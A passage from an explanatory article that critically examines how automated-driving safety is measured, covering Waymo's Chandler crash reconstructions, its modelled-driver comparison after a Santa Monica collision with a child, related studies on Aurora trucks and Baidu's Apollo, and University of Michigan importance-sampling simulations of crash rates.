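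Weighting could in principle make a national sample resemble Chandler in road type, speed limit, population density and weather. Scanlon and colleagues say that no widely accepted method for this exists, and that large national collections of reconstructed fatal crashes are generally not available. Using every fatal crash they could get from one city was therefore a sensible choice.

Ten years of records yielded only three cyclist cases and two head-on cases in the responder role. If engineers tuned the software until it passed these 91 simulations, it might handle Chandler's past crashes better without improving on future ones. Waymo therefore considers the crashes for inclusion in a much larger library of test scenarios, which also draws on other crash databases, ordinary driving and the company's own road tests.

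Even the local sample does not match the service area exactly, because in 2021 the service left out part of Chandler and included parts of other suburbs. Every crash with a recorded road condition happened on a dry surface, and no simulated road had a speed limit above 45 mph. The study is therefore weak evidence about rain, motorways or cities with very different streets. Like the German sample, this one contained many older cars without automatic emergency braking. In the three crashes that the ADS could not change, a newer car coming up behind it might have braked by itself.

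### One reconstruction per crash

Waymo used a single reconstruction of each crash. The main exception was the timing of traffic lights. If a light might have been changing from green to amber as the ADS approached, the researchers tried the possible timings at half-second intervals and counted the worst result.

They also ran every simulation five times, and no case switched between a crash and a miss. This is reassuring because the software can behave slightly differently on identical inputs. But all five runs of a case used the same account of the crash, so any error in it, such as a wrong speed for a car, would affect all five.

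Small errors in a reconstruction can change whether the simulated cars collide. For example, a car that brakes from 40 mph at 7 metres per second squared and hits another at 13 mph, the impact speed in the best of the mitigated cases, needed only another 2.4 metres to stop. Braking about 0.13 seconds sooner would have given it that distance. Police evidence can seldom establish the other car's movements that precisely. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the avoided crashes also had small margins, so a slightly different reconstruction could have turned them into collisions.

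Such errors probably matter most for the 12 crashes that the ADS avoided only with an urgent manoeuvre. If it had failed to avoid all 12, its success rate as the responder would have been 51% instead of 82%. If it had instead avoided the four crashes it only mitigated, the rate would have been 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows that the exact figure is not very reliable.

The records hardly ever describe traffic that was not part of the crash, and the simulator had buildings and trees but mostly no other vehicles. No van hid a pedestrian from the ADS, no car in the next lane stopped it from swerving, and no vehicle was close behind when it braked hard. This probably helped the ADS. The pedestrian results may have benefited most, because in nine of the ten responder cases a pedestrian walked across the car's path, and success in such cases depends heavily on seeing the person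 early.

Missing traffic may also help to explain why the ADS could avoid 20 fatal crashes without doing anything urgent, since a vehicle that nobody recorded may have blocked the original driver's view. Scanlon and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that the original drivers may not have been paying attention or that the reconstructed paths may be inaccurate. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), found that a model of an always attentive driver prevented 10 of 16 conflicts from Chandler's fatal crashes, compared with 12 for the ADS. This suggests that constant attention could account for much of the system's advantage over the original drivers, but it can't show whether the reconstructions were too easy, since the ADS and the driver model faced the same ones.

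The simulated sensors always performed at their average level. If an ADS usually needs 0.3 seconds to recognise a hazard but takes 1.5 seconds in one case out of a hundred, the average is still about 0.3 seconds. A test at the average would never include the slow case, which is the one most likely to end in a crash. Scanlon and colleagues make the plausible but untested assumption that an ADS varies less than people do because it doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted.

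Assuming that the other driver never reacts usually makes crashes harder for the ADS to avoid. In the real crashes behind *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, drivers mostly responded to the emergency by slowing down, which gives the other party more room. One of the head-on cases could be an exception. The ADS moved to the right within its lane and let the oncoming car pass behind it, but the result might have been different if the oncoming driver had suddenly steered back.

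These errors bias the results in different directions, and the study gives no way to estimate their combined effect. The general finding that the ADS could handle many of Chandler's fatal conflicts is fairly robust because so many cases needed no urgent action, but the exact percentages are much less robust.

### Failures that human crash records do not contain

The ADS avoided all 52 initiator crashes, but this is the study's least informative result about whether the ADS causes crashes of its own. In each of these crashes, a human driver had made a fatal mistake, such as running a red light or drifting out of a lane. Like the German sample, the study leaves out situations that people handle without trouble but an ADS might not.

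This gap could be serious. Suppose an ADS never starts the kinds of crashes that humans start, but has a fault of its own that kills someone once every 50 million miles. It would avoid all 52 crashes in Waymo's study, yet cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 1.09 that RAND used.

Even for human mistakes, 52 successes do not rule out occasional failures. A system that failed in one of every 20 such cases would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 52.

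Scanlon and colleagues accept that an ADS may fail in ways that people don't, and that human drivers may misread its intentions or behave differently around it, which would produce new crashes in the responder role as well. They reply that Waymo never meant this study to stand alone. To look for failures of its own system, the company also analyses hazards systematically, checks how the hardware detects and responds to faults, simulates billions of miles of ordinary service and introduces new vehicles with trained drivers on board.

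*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes another method, which starts from the system's own driving. When a test driver takes over, engineers simulate the next few seconds without the takeover to see whether the ADS would have crashed. The events before the takeover are real, including any mistakes the ADS made, so the method can uncover a failure that no human driver has ever had, as long as it occurs during the test miles. It still relies on a model of how the people nearby would have behaved.

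The reply is a good one, because no single test can cover everything and fatal conflicts are so rare that road testing would hardly ever produce them. But it means that evidence on whether the ADS will cause new kinds of crashes has to come from the other methods, since the Chandler simulations can't provide it, however good their results.

### Rear-end strikes in simulation and on the road

Waymo's fleet has since driven enough miles that the simulated crashes can be compared with real ones. In the study, the only crashes that the automated driver left unchanged were those in which one vehicle struck another from behind. On the road, front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction among the main types of injury crash, at 48%.

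This agreement supports the idea that an ADS has much less control over the driver behind it than over its own driving. It is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because almost any simulator would have produced the same result. If a car is stopped at a red light and the driver behind never brakes, they will collide however good the simulated sensors are. A rough calculation without any simulation works just as well. Each two-vehicle front-to-rear crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so a fleet that never struck the car ahead and was struck as often as human drivers would have about 50% fewer of these crashes.

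It was also not much of a forecast, because the study contained only three such crashes and Scanlon and colleagues already noted that the remaining collisions fitted Waymo's earlier road data.

The ADS changed nothing in the simulated strikes, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's count put Waymo's rate of being struck in two-vehicle rear-end crashes 40% below the human rate. With only 13 crashes, the difference could be partly chance. If it is real, smoother driving may prevent some of these conflicts, an effect the simulation can't measure because it always puts the other car on a collision course.

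Intersections provide a more demanding comparison. If average drivers initiate half of their intersection crashes, an ADS that avoids all of those and 81% of the rest should have about 90% fewer intersection crashes than they do. On the road, Waymo has 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries. The figures are reasonably close, but the simulation used fatal crashes from one suburb and software from 2021, while the road data cover injuries of all severities in five areas over several years. The calculation also leaves out any change in how often the ADS meets such conflicts, so the figures could easily be close only because errors cancel out.

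In simulation the ADS avoided all 16 pedestrian crashes, whereas the real fleet has had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, 93% fewer than expected from human drivers. These results are consistent, because a system that avoided 93% of such crashes would avoid all 16 almost a third of the time. Avoiding every crash in such a small sample therefore doesn't show that the system would avoid every crash on the road.

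Waymo deliberately simulated only the first two parties to collide, so it did not test what the ADS does as a third vehicle caught up in a crash between others. The road data include these secondary crashes, which account for 23 of the fleet's 183 injury crashes and show the second-smallest reduction, at 59%.

None of these comparisons tests the study's claim about deaths, for which Waymo still has too few miles.

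### Tests by Aurora and with Baidu's software

Outsiders could request the same police records, but they could not repeat the study exactly because only Waymo can run the Waymo Driver in its simulator. Others have used the same approach with different vehicles and crashes.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, studied fatal truck crashes between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reported that the company started with 32 crashes and considered 29 relevant to its service. Beuse's *Preventing fatal collisions* (2023) said that Aurora's system would have prevented all 29. The system replaced the initiating vehicle in every one, so this result matches Waymo's 52 out of 52 and has the same weakness. Aurora also varied the speeds and positions, which is a better test than a single version of each crash, but the company's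 blog post does not give enough detail to check the work.

A year later Aurora simulated 14 fatal crashes on a Californian motorway, this time with its truck in several roles. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) claims only that the system would not have caused any of the crashes, which is weaker than claiming it would have avoided them all. A disclaimer says that details may differ between the simulations and the original crashes.

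A larger study, *How would autonomous vehicles behave in real-world crash scenarios?* (2024), reconstructed 453 crashes in China and replaced each of the 596 passenger cars in turn with one driven by Apollo, an ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo avoided the crash in 363 simulations, or 61%, and reduced the injuries in the other 233. Each crash had video of the moments before it, which is better evidence than most police files.

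Across both roles, Waymo's system avoided 84 out of 91 crashes, or 92%. The 61% and 92% figures come from different crashes, so the gap between them does not show that Waymo's software is better. The mix of roles can't fully explain the gap, since Waymo's system avoided 82% even as the responder. But if the Chinese sample had more cars that were hit from behind, for instance, any ADS would have scored lower on it. The pattern was the same in both studies. In the crashes that Apollo did not avoid, it was in a passive position and a human driver did something abnormal.

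Results look worse when researchers vary the crashes. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used the same Chinese database, put Apollo in the rear car of a typical rear-end crash and varied both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's braking. A search algorithm then looked for dangerous cases among the 60,480 resulting versions. Apollo crashed in some of them, whereas Waymo's system had avoided both crashes in which it was simulated as the rear car. Some versions may leave almost no time to stop, and recombining the values can produce situations that never occur on a road. The number of crashes found is therefore not a crash rate, but the method can show where the system begins to fail.

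*SoVAR* (2024) also tested Apollo, in scenarios built from written accident reports, and found five types of safety violation. Apollo was not responsible for every collision, but it did make some of the errors. Scenarios based on human crashes can therefore expose faults in an ADS, though a perfect score on them does not rule out other faults.

Outside researchers who want to build such tests often have only official crash records, which leave many details to be guessed. Salsabil and Elbaum (2026), in *TRACE*, started with 100 American records from the national fatal-crash database. They dropped 35 because of incomplete data, inconsistent locations or roads with bridges and tunnels their software could not handle, and another 13 because the simulated vehicles did not collide. For the remaining 52, a language model estimated where each vehicle had started. They accepted a reconstruction if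 the impact was within 5 metres of the reported place and roughly matched the reported damage and direction of travel. At 40 mph a car covers 5 metres in 0.28 seconds, about twice the time that separated a 13 mph impact from a miss in the braking example. They did not test an ADS on these crashes, but they published the scenarios and code so others can.

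## Comparing a collision in Santa Monica with a modelled human driver

In the Chandler replays, Waymo's system took the place of drivers who had crashed, many of whom police had reported as impaired. A driving system ought to do better than an impaired driver, so Waymo also compares its system with a mathematical model of a sober driver who is watching the road. In January 2026 it used such a comparison to defend its system after one of its driverless cars hit a child.

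### The collision on 24th Street

The most detailed public account of the collision is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures. On 23 January, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board and drove north at 17 mph.

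Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) after the car had left an adjacent 15 mph school zone.

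Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and calls the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

Both impact speeds come from Waymo. Its crash report to the government, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives a speed of 6 mph. The NTSB gives the 17 mph but no impact speed, although it has video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

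Local police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. In the Chandler study's terms, she was the initiator and the Waymo was the responder. Those roles do not determine whether the car was going too fast for the street.

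### A driver who is always watching

Waymo did not name its model in the statement, but the description fits NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). NIEON represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted and is already looking towards the danger when it appears. Scanlon and colleagues, who used NIEON in their follow-up to the Chandler study, point out that no one drives like this all the time, so it is a more demanding standard than an average driver.

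Simpler models give the driver a fixed reaction time, as the UN regulation on automated lane keeping does. But people respond to some dangers sooner than to others, and *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure a reaction time. NIEON instead bases the response time on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up.

A driver following another car at first expects it to keep going. Then its brake lights come on and the gap shrinks until it is obvious that the car is stopping. An analyst marks two moments, when the first surprising evidence appears and when the evidence is clear. A statistical model uses the time between them to predict when an attentive driver would respond. Waymo has a library of scenarios that defines, for each scenario, the original expectation, the surprising alternative and the two moments.

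Once the driver responds, braking increases at 30 metres per second cubed and reaches its maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared after 0.28 seconds. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left or right, and discard any swerve that leaves the road or hits something beside it.

Waymo fitted the response times to recordings of everyday driving and derived the braking and steering values from human crashes and near-crashes. Scanlon and colleagues describe these recordings only in general terms, so their study doesn't show how many of the events resembled a child stepping out between queued cars. NIEON also uses a single response time for each scenario, although response times vary among attentive drivers.

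### Results on the Chandler crashes

Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON on the 16 responder cases from Chandler in which Waymo's system had to brake or steer hard.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection crashes avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on crashes avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All crashes avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

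Waymo's system avoided only two more of the 16 crashes than NIEON did, and any errors in the reconstructions would affect both sets of simulations. But Waymo's system avoided every crash that NIEON avoided. In all six crashes that NIEON could not avoid, someone turned left across its path. Waymo's system had the lower injury risk each time, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

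The simulation also set the delay in each part of Waymo's software to the 95th percentile, making it slower than usual. This makes the software's advantage in reaction time more credible.

These results cover only part of safe driving. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance, which means driving so that an emergency does not arise, from collision avoidance, which means reacting once it has. Keeping a safe distance and slowing down where parked cars block the view are examples of conflict avoidance. In Chandler, conflict avoidance accounted for 20 of the 32 responder crashes that Waymo's system avoided, and NIEON was not used as a benchmark for any of those 20.

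### The calculation Waymo has not published

Waymo does not appear to have published its calculation for Santa Monica. Its statement gives the 14 mph result but not the response time, the braking or the distance at which the girl became visible. In the version quoted by KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the words "peer-reviewed model" link to a Waymo post from 2022, more than three years before the collision. Peer review of the model's method would not have checked the values Waymo later entered for this collision.

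NHTSA asked Waymo for every analysis and simulation related to the incident. The space for the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The agency may have received the calculation, but outsiders can't check it.

They can work out roughly what the claim implies. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *u* to speed *v* covers this distance:

distance = (u² − v²) / 2a

Suppose both the Waymo and the human driver brake at 0.8 g, or 7.85 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The Waymo therefore began braking 2 metres earlier. At 17 mph a car covers 2 metres in about 0.27 seconds, so the human driver would have braked that much later.

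If braking builds up gradually in both cars, as it does in NIEON, the delay is about 0.25 seconds. An automated system could quite plausibly respond that much sooner than an attentive person.

The 14 mph figure is sensitive to small changes in when the modelled driver brakes, however. If the driver had braked a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16 mph. An analyst has to decide when a child emerging between two cars first became surprising, and could easily be off by a tenth of a second. The Waymo would still have hit her at a lower speed in either case, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

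### The speed the model inherits

NIEON simulates a human driver's response only once the conflict begins. Until then, the simulated car follows the automated car's path at the same speed. If Waymo used the model as in the Chandler study, the "fully attentive human driver" in its comparison therefore drives past a queue of cars near a school at 17 mph.

In one of the Chandler crashes, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. Waymo's system approached at the limit, so NIEON, the modelled attentive driver, did too. NIEON could not slow down enough before the impact and ended up with a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original driver.

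The approach speed matters in the Santa Monica comparison. Suppose the attentive driver brakes one second after the girl comes into view. At 17 mph, the car covers 7.6 metres in that second and another 1.2 metres while braking to 14 mph, the speed at impact, so the girl must have been 8.8 metres away when she came into view. At 12 mph, the car covers 5.4 metres in the same second and needs 1.8 metres to brake, so it stops 1.6 metres short of her.

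Waymo has not said what delay it used, but this result holds for any delay longer than about 0.29 seconds. A longer delay helps the slower driver in this calculation, because a driver at 17 mph who waits longer and still hits the girl at 14 mph must have started further away from her. If braking builds up gradually, the threshold falls to about 0.14 seconds, and hardly anyone could see a child and start braking that quickly.

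The table shows the impact speeds for other approach speeds, again assuming a one-second delay for the human driver and 0.73 seconds for the automated system.

| Approach speed | Attentive human driver | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 24 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 8 mph | Stops in time |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Approaching 2 mph more slowly helps the human driver nearly as much as reacting 0.27 seconds sooner. The automated car would have needed to go only slightly slower to stop before reaching the girl, at any speed below about 15.9 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²) if it braked equally hard from the same point. That figure is the same for any braking rate, provided the rate is constant.

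This comparison is an illustration rather than a reconstruction, because it keeps the girl in one place and puts every car at the same distance when she appears. In reality she was moving fast and had crossed most of the car's width before it hit her, so a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her even without stopping. A car that had been slower since the corner would also have been further back when she stepped out. Waymo's alignment procedure in Chandler was designed to remove such chance differences in timing.

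### Quick reactions and appropriate caution

Giving both drivers the same approach makes sense, because if the modelled driver had also been slower or further away, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from reaction time. Santa Monica also had no original human driver whose speed Waymo could have used in the model. The comparison is a reasonable test of reaction, and Waymo is probably right that the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have.

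The speed of 17 mph was 8 mph below the street's limit, and the table suggests that a human driver at the limit would have hit the girl without slowing. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

The comparison cannot show that the car approached carefully enough, because it assumes the modelled human driver approached in the same way. Scanlon and colleagues say that NIEON does not model how a driver handles blocked views or slows down when unsure what others will do. They intend their results only as an evaluation of how Waymo's system reacts after a conflict has emerged. Waymo's statement about Santa Monica omits that limit, although a blocked view was central to the collision.

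NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account, which draws on the videos, describes a queue of vehicles. Either way, a careful driver could have expected children to get out of cars there.

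The agency also plans to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools and whether it obeys posted limits. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, so the Waymo may have left the 15 mph zone at the limit and accelerated gently, or it may already have been speeding inside the zone. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed at the boundary, but the car's data should.

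Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would not have needed a panic stop because they would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

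Koopman makes a strong case for caution, but he does not establish how fast careful people actually drive past such a queue. Researchers could measure this by recording traffic outside schools at drop-off time. Scanlon and colleagues suggest building a second reference model to cover conflict avoidance, which could include these speeds. Waymo could then compare its vehicle's approach, as well as its reaction, with a careful driver's.

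A single collision is also little evidence of how often Waymos hit children. KQED reported that federal records showed one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child, but calculating a rate from two contacts requires a measure of exposure. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. Those answers are also blank in the public copy.

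Neither federal investigation appears to have produced a public conclusion. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. A November Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gave no outcome.

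## Estimating crash rates in simulated traffic at the University of Michigan

Waymo's replays and its comparisons with a modelled driver start from a chosen conflict, so knowing which conflicts a vehicle passed does not give its crash rate per mile. Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan aim to estimate that rate by letting an ADS drive in virtual traffic.

Others had already argued for estimating a probability instead of judging whether the driving is correct. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of an ADS that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. People can disagree about whether that is correct driving, but a simulation can still estimate the chance of a dangerous event in ordinary traffic.

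Crash rates are hard to estimate because crashes are so rare. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider this rarity the root of the field's slow progress. It slows the testing of vehicles in simulated traffic, and it makes realistically dangerous traffic hard to simulate. The Michigan group has made much more progress on the first problem than on the second.

### Virtual traffic that can crash

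Standard traffic simulators are of little use for estimating crash rates. The drivers in SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, follow simple rules that prevent collisions. The Michigan group fits a statistical model to naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people on everyday trips. Every tenth of a second, the model uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to assign a probability to each action a simulated driver could take, such as braking gently or changing lanes. The simulator picks each driver's action at random according to these probabilities, moves the vehicles and repeats.

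*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same simulated automated vehicle in both kinds of traffic over 5 million runs of 400 metres, or about 1.2 million miles. The vehicle had no crashes in SUMO's traffic and 276 in the fitted traffic. The zero doesn't indicate how safe the vehicle is. The 276 works out at 230 crashes per million miles, compared with about three recorded crashes per million miles for American drivers, but the crash count alone doesn't show whether the vehicle drove badly or the traffic was too dangerous.

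### Making crashes common and counting each one for less

Suppose a vehicle crashes in one run per million. By the rule in RAND's calculation, estimating that rate to within 30% at 95% confidence requires (1.96 / 0.3)² crashes, or about 43, which would take about 43 million runs.

Importance sampling, which makes dangerous cases more common and gives each crash less weight, reduces the number of runs:

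crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum, over all runs, of P(A | xᵢ) × W(xᵢ), where W(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

- n is the number of runs.
- xᵢ is the traffic in run i, meaning where every vehicle starts and what every other driver then does.
- A is a crash, and P(A | xᵢ) is the chance that the tested vehicle crashes in that traffic. In practice the tester records 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
- P(xᵢ) is the probability of that traffic in the natural model.
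- q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered traffic that the tester actually runs.
- W(xᵢ) is the weight. If the alteration makes some course of events 1,000 times as likely, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In the example below, the vehicle only ever crashes when another car makes a dangerous cut-in.

| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
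| Chance of a crash in such a run | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Runs that end in a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Runs needed for ±30% | 43 million | About 810 |

Real traffic is harder because so much can vary. A 20-second overtaking scenario in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) has more than 1,400 variables. The weight for a run is a product with one factor for each time step:

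W = the product, over all time steps, of P(u | s) / q(u | s)

Here s is the position and speed of every vehicle at that step, and u is what the other drivers do next. If the altered traffic made the chosen actions 10% more likely at each of 200 steps, the weight would be 1.1⁻²⁰⁰, or about five billionths. Weights would then vary so much between runs that a few runs would determine the estimate.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by making only selected drivers behave dangerously, and only at selected moments. Otherwise, everyone follows the natural probabilities, so P and q are equal and those steps don't change the weight.

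### Training the other drivers

The 2021 method used hand-written rules to decide when a driver should do something dangerous. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well.

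At each step, a formula estimates which nearby vehicle could most easily cause a crash within about a second, and by what manoeuvre. The network then sets only the probability that this vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. The network scores better when the crash-rate estimate varies less from run to run, because a steadier estimate needs fewer runs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every run ends without a crash, and the network learns nothing from those runs. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the moments when nothing the other drivers could do would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins up the rest. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The network learned to cause more crashes with the dense method, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, but made no progress with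 the ordinary one. They also proved that deleting these moments removes noise from the learning without changing its average direction.

A network that collects its own training data can also improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. Those crashes then drop out of the data, and the estimated crash rate is too low. Feng and colleagues had this problem and solved it by collecting the data under a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance at each critical moment.

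### How much faster, and how close

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated automated drivers on virtual highways and also simulated a real German roundabout. They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway loop and at Mcity, the university's urban test track. The car was alone on the track, but a simulator bypassed its sensors and sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. Those vehicles reacted to the car's movements.

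The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, this time at 90% confidence. Reaching that precision in natural traffic requires about 30 crashes.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
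| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Mcity track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common, but it cut the number of runs needed by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 runs would have been enough.

The track results show that the method works with a real car, but not how often that car would crash on a real road, because Feng and colleagues used simplified traffic models to save effort. The traffic was also extremely hostile. For the results to reach that precision in 117 laps of Mcity, the car must have had a virtual crash in at least a fifth of them.

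To check the weights, the group ran the two-lane test 234 million times in natural traffic and 3.15 million times in trained traffic. The crash rates, crash types, impact speeds and near misses agreed to within the precision of the test. The natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes, so its crash rate is uncertain by about a third in either direction. The comparison by crash type is even less precise, because it divides those 37 crashes among four types. The group ran these checks on its own method, but it has published the code and data.

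The weights also have a mathematical justification. If every course of events that could end in a crash remains possible in the altered traffic, the estimates will on average equal those from natural traffic. A single test can still be misleading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain that the formula for finding dangerous moments uses a model of human driving in place of the tested vehicle, whose software the tester can't inspect. If the ADS has a fault that people don't have, such as braking for no reason, it may crash at a moment that the formula doesn't identify as dangerous, while the traffic is behaving naturally.

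Crashes of that kind would stay as rare as in plain simulation, and each could count in full. One of them in the 91,000 runs on the two-lane highway would raise the estimated crash rate about seventyfold. More often none would occur, and the estimate would be too low, but its narrow error range would not show this.

### An error that more runs cannot remove

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimates match plain simulation in the same traffic model. They also make a claim that is much harder to support, that results in this traffic "can represent the safety performance of AVs in the real world" because the model comes entirely from driving data.

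Suppose the model in the cut-in example has drivers making the dangerous cut-in half as often as real drivers do. P(xᵢ) is then half what it should be for every run with a cut-in, so every crash gets half the weight it should. The estimate settles at 0.5 crashes per million runs instead of 1. With a precision of 30%, the tester would report a range of 0.35 to 0.65, which excludes the true rate, and extra runs would only narrow the range around the wrong number. If these cut-ins caused 40% of all crashes, the estimated total crash rate would be 20% too low. If the model left them out, the estimate would include none of the crashes they cause.

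Importance sampling therefore reduces the amount of simulated driving, but not the amount of real driving needed to learn how people drive. To measure a manoeuvre's frequency to within 30%, a modeller needs about 43 recorded examples. If drivers make the manoeuvre once in a million miles, collecting those examples takes about 43 million miles of recordings.

Even large datasets are small by this standard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset to design scenario tests. A type of cut-in that accounts for one in 100,000 would have an 89% chance of not appearing among them.

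### Matching the crashes at one roundabout

The group has tried to check its simulated traffic against real crashes. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, modelled a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the path of every vehicle, and police reports and video supplied details of the crashes.

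Yan and colleagues' main neural network predicts the next moves of all the vehicles together. On its own, it produced far too many crashes because its training data contained few examples of people escaping danger. They therefore added a second network that moves vehicles apart when the first one predicts a collision, and a component that lets a small share of the predicted collisions happen. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in real traffic. The mix of crash types also matched that of real traffic.

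The Michigan researchers chose the share of collisions to let through so that the simulated crash rate would match the real one, so this match is not an independent test. They began with a guess, ran the simulation, multiplied the share by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, and repeated. They then set a separate share for each type of crash. If the main network had predicted ten times as many collisions, they would have let through a tenth of the share, and the crash rates would have matched just as well.

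The other comparisons are more informative because Yan and colleagues did not tune the model directly to them. The model closely reproduced vehicle speeds, the gaps at which drivers gave way, the severity of crashes, and how soon one vehicle reached a spot that another had just left, which is a common measure of near misses. These results come from a single roundabout. The team also modelled one in Germany, but checked only normal driving there. They warn that people may behave differently around automated vehicles.

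### Adding human error

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Michigan took a different approach to rare behaviour by adding mistakes to the traffic model. They accept that a model fitted to driving data may not produce dangerous events as often as they occur in reality, because the data contain so few of them. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The driver may then cut in dangerously, run a red light or fail to give way.

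They then adjust the probability of each kind of mistake to fit crash records, using this equation:

simulated frequency of crash type k = the sum, over all kinds of mistake i, of Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ

Aₖᵢ is how much mistake i currently contributes to crash type k, and Iᵢ is the factor by which the researchers change the probability of that mistake. They choose the factors that bring the simulated frequencies closest to the recorded ones. Doubling a mistake's probability roughly, but not exactly, doubles the crashes it causes, so they limit each factor to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment.

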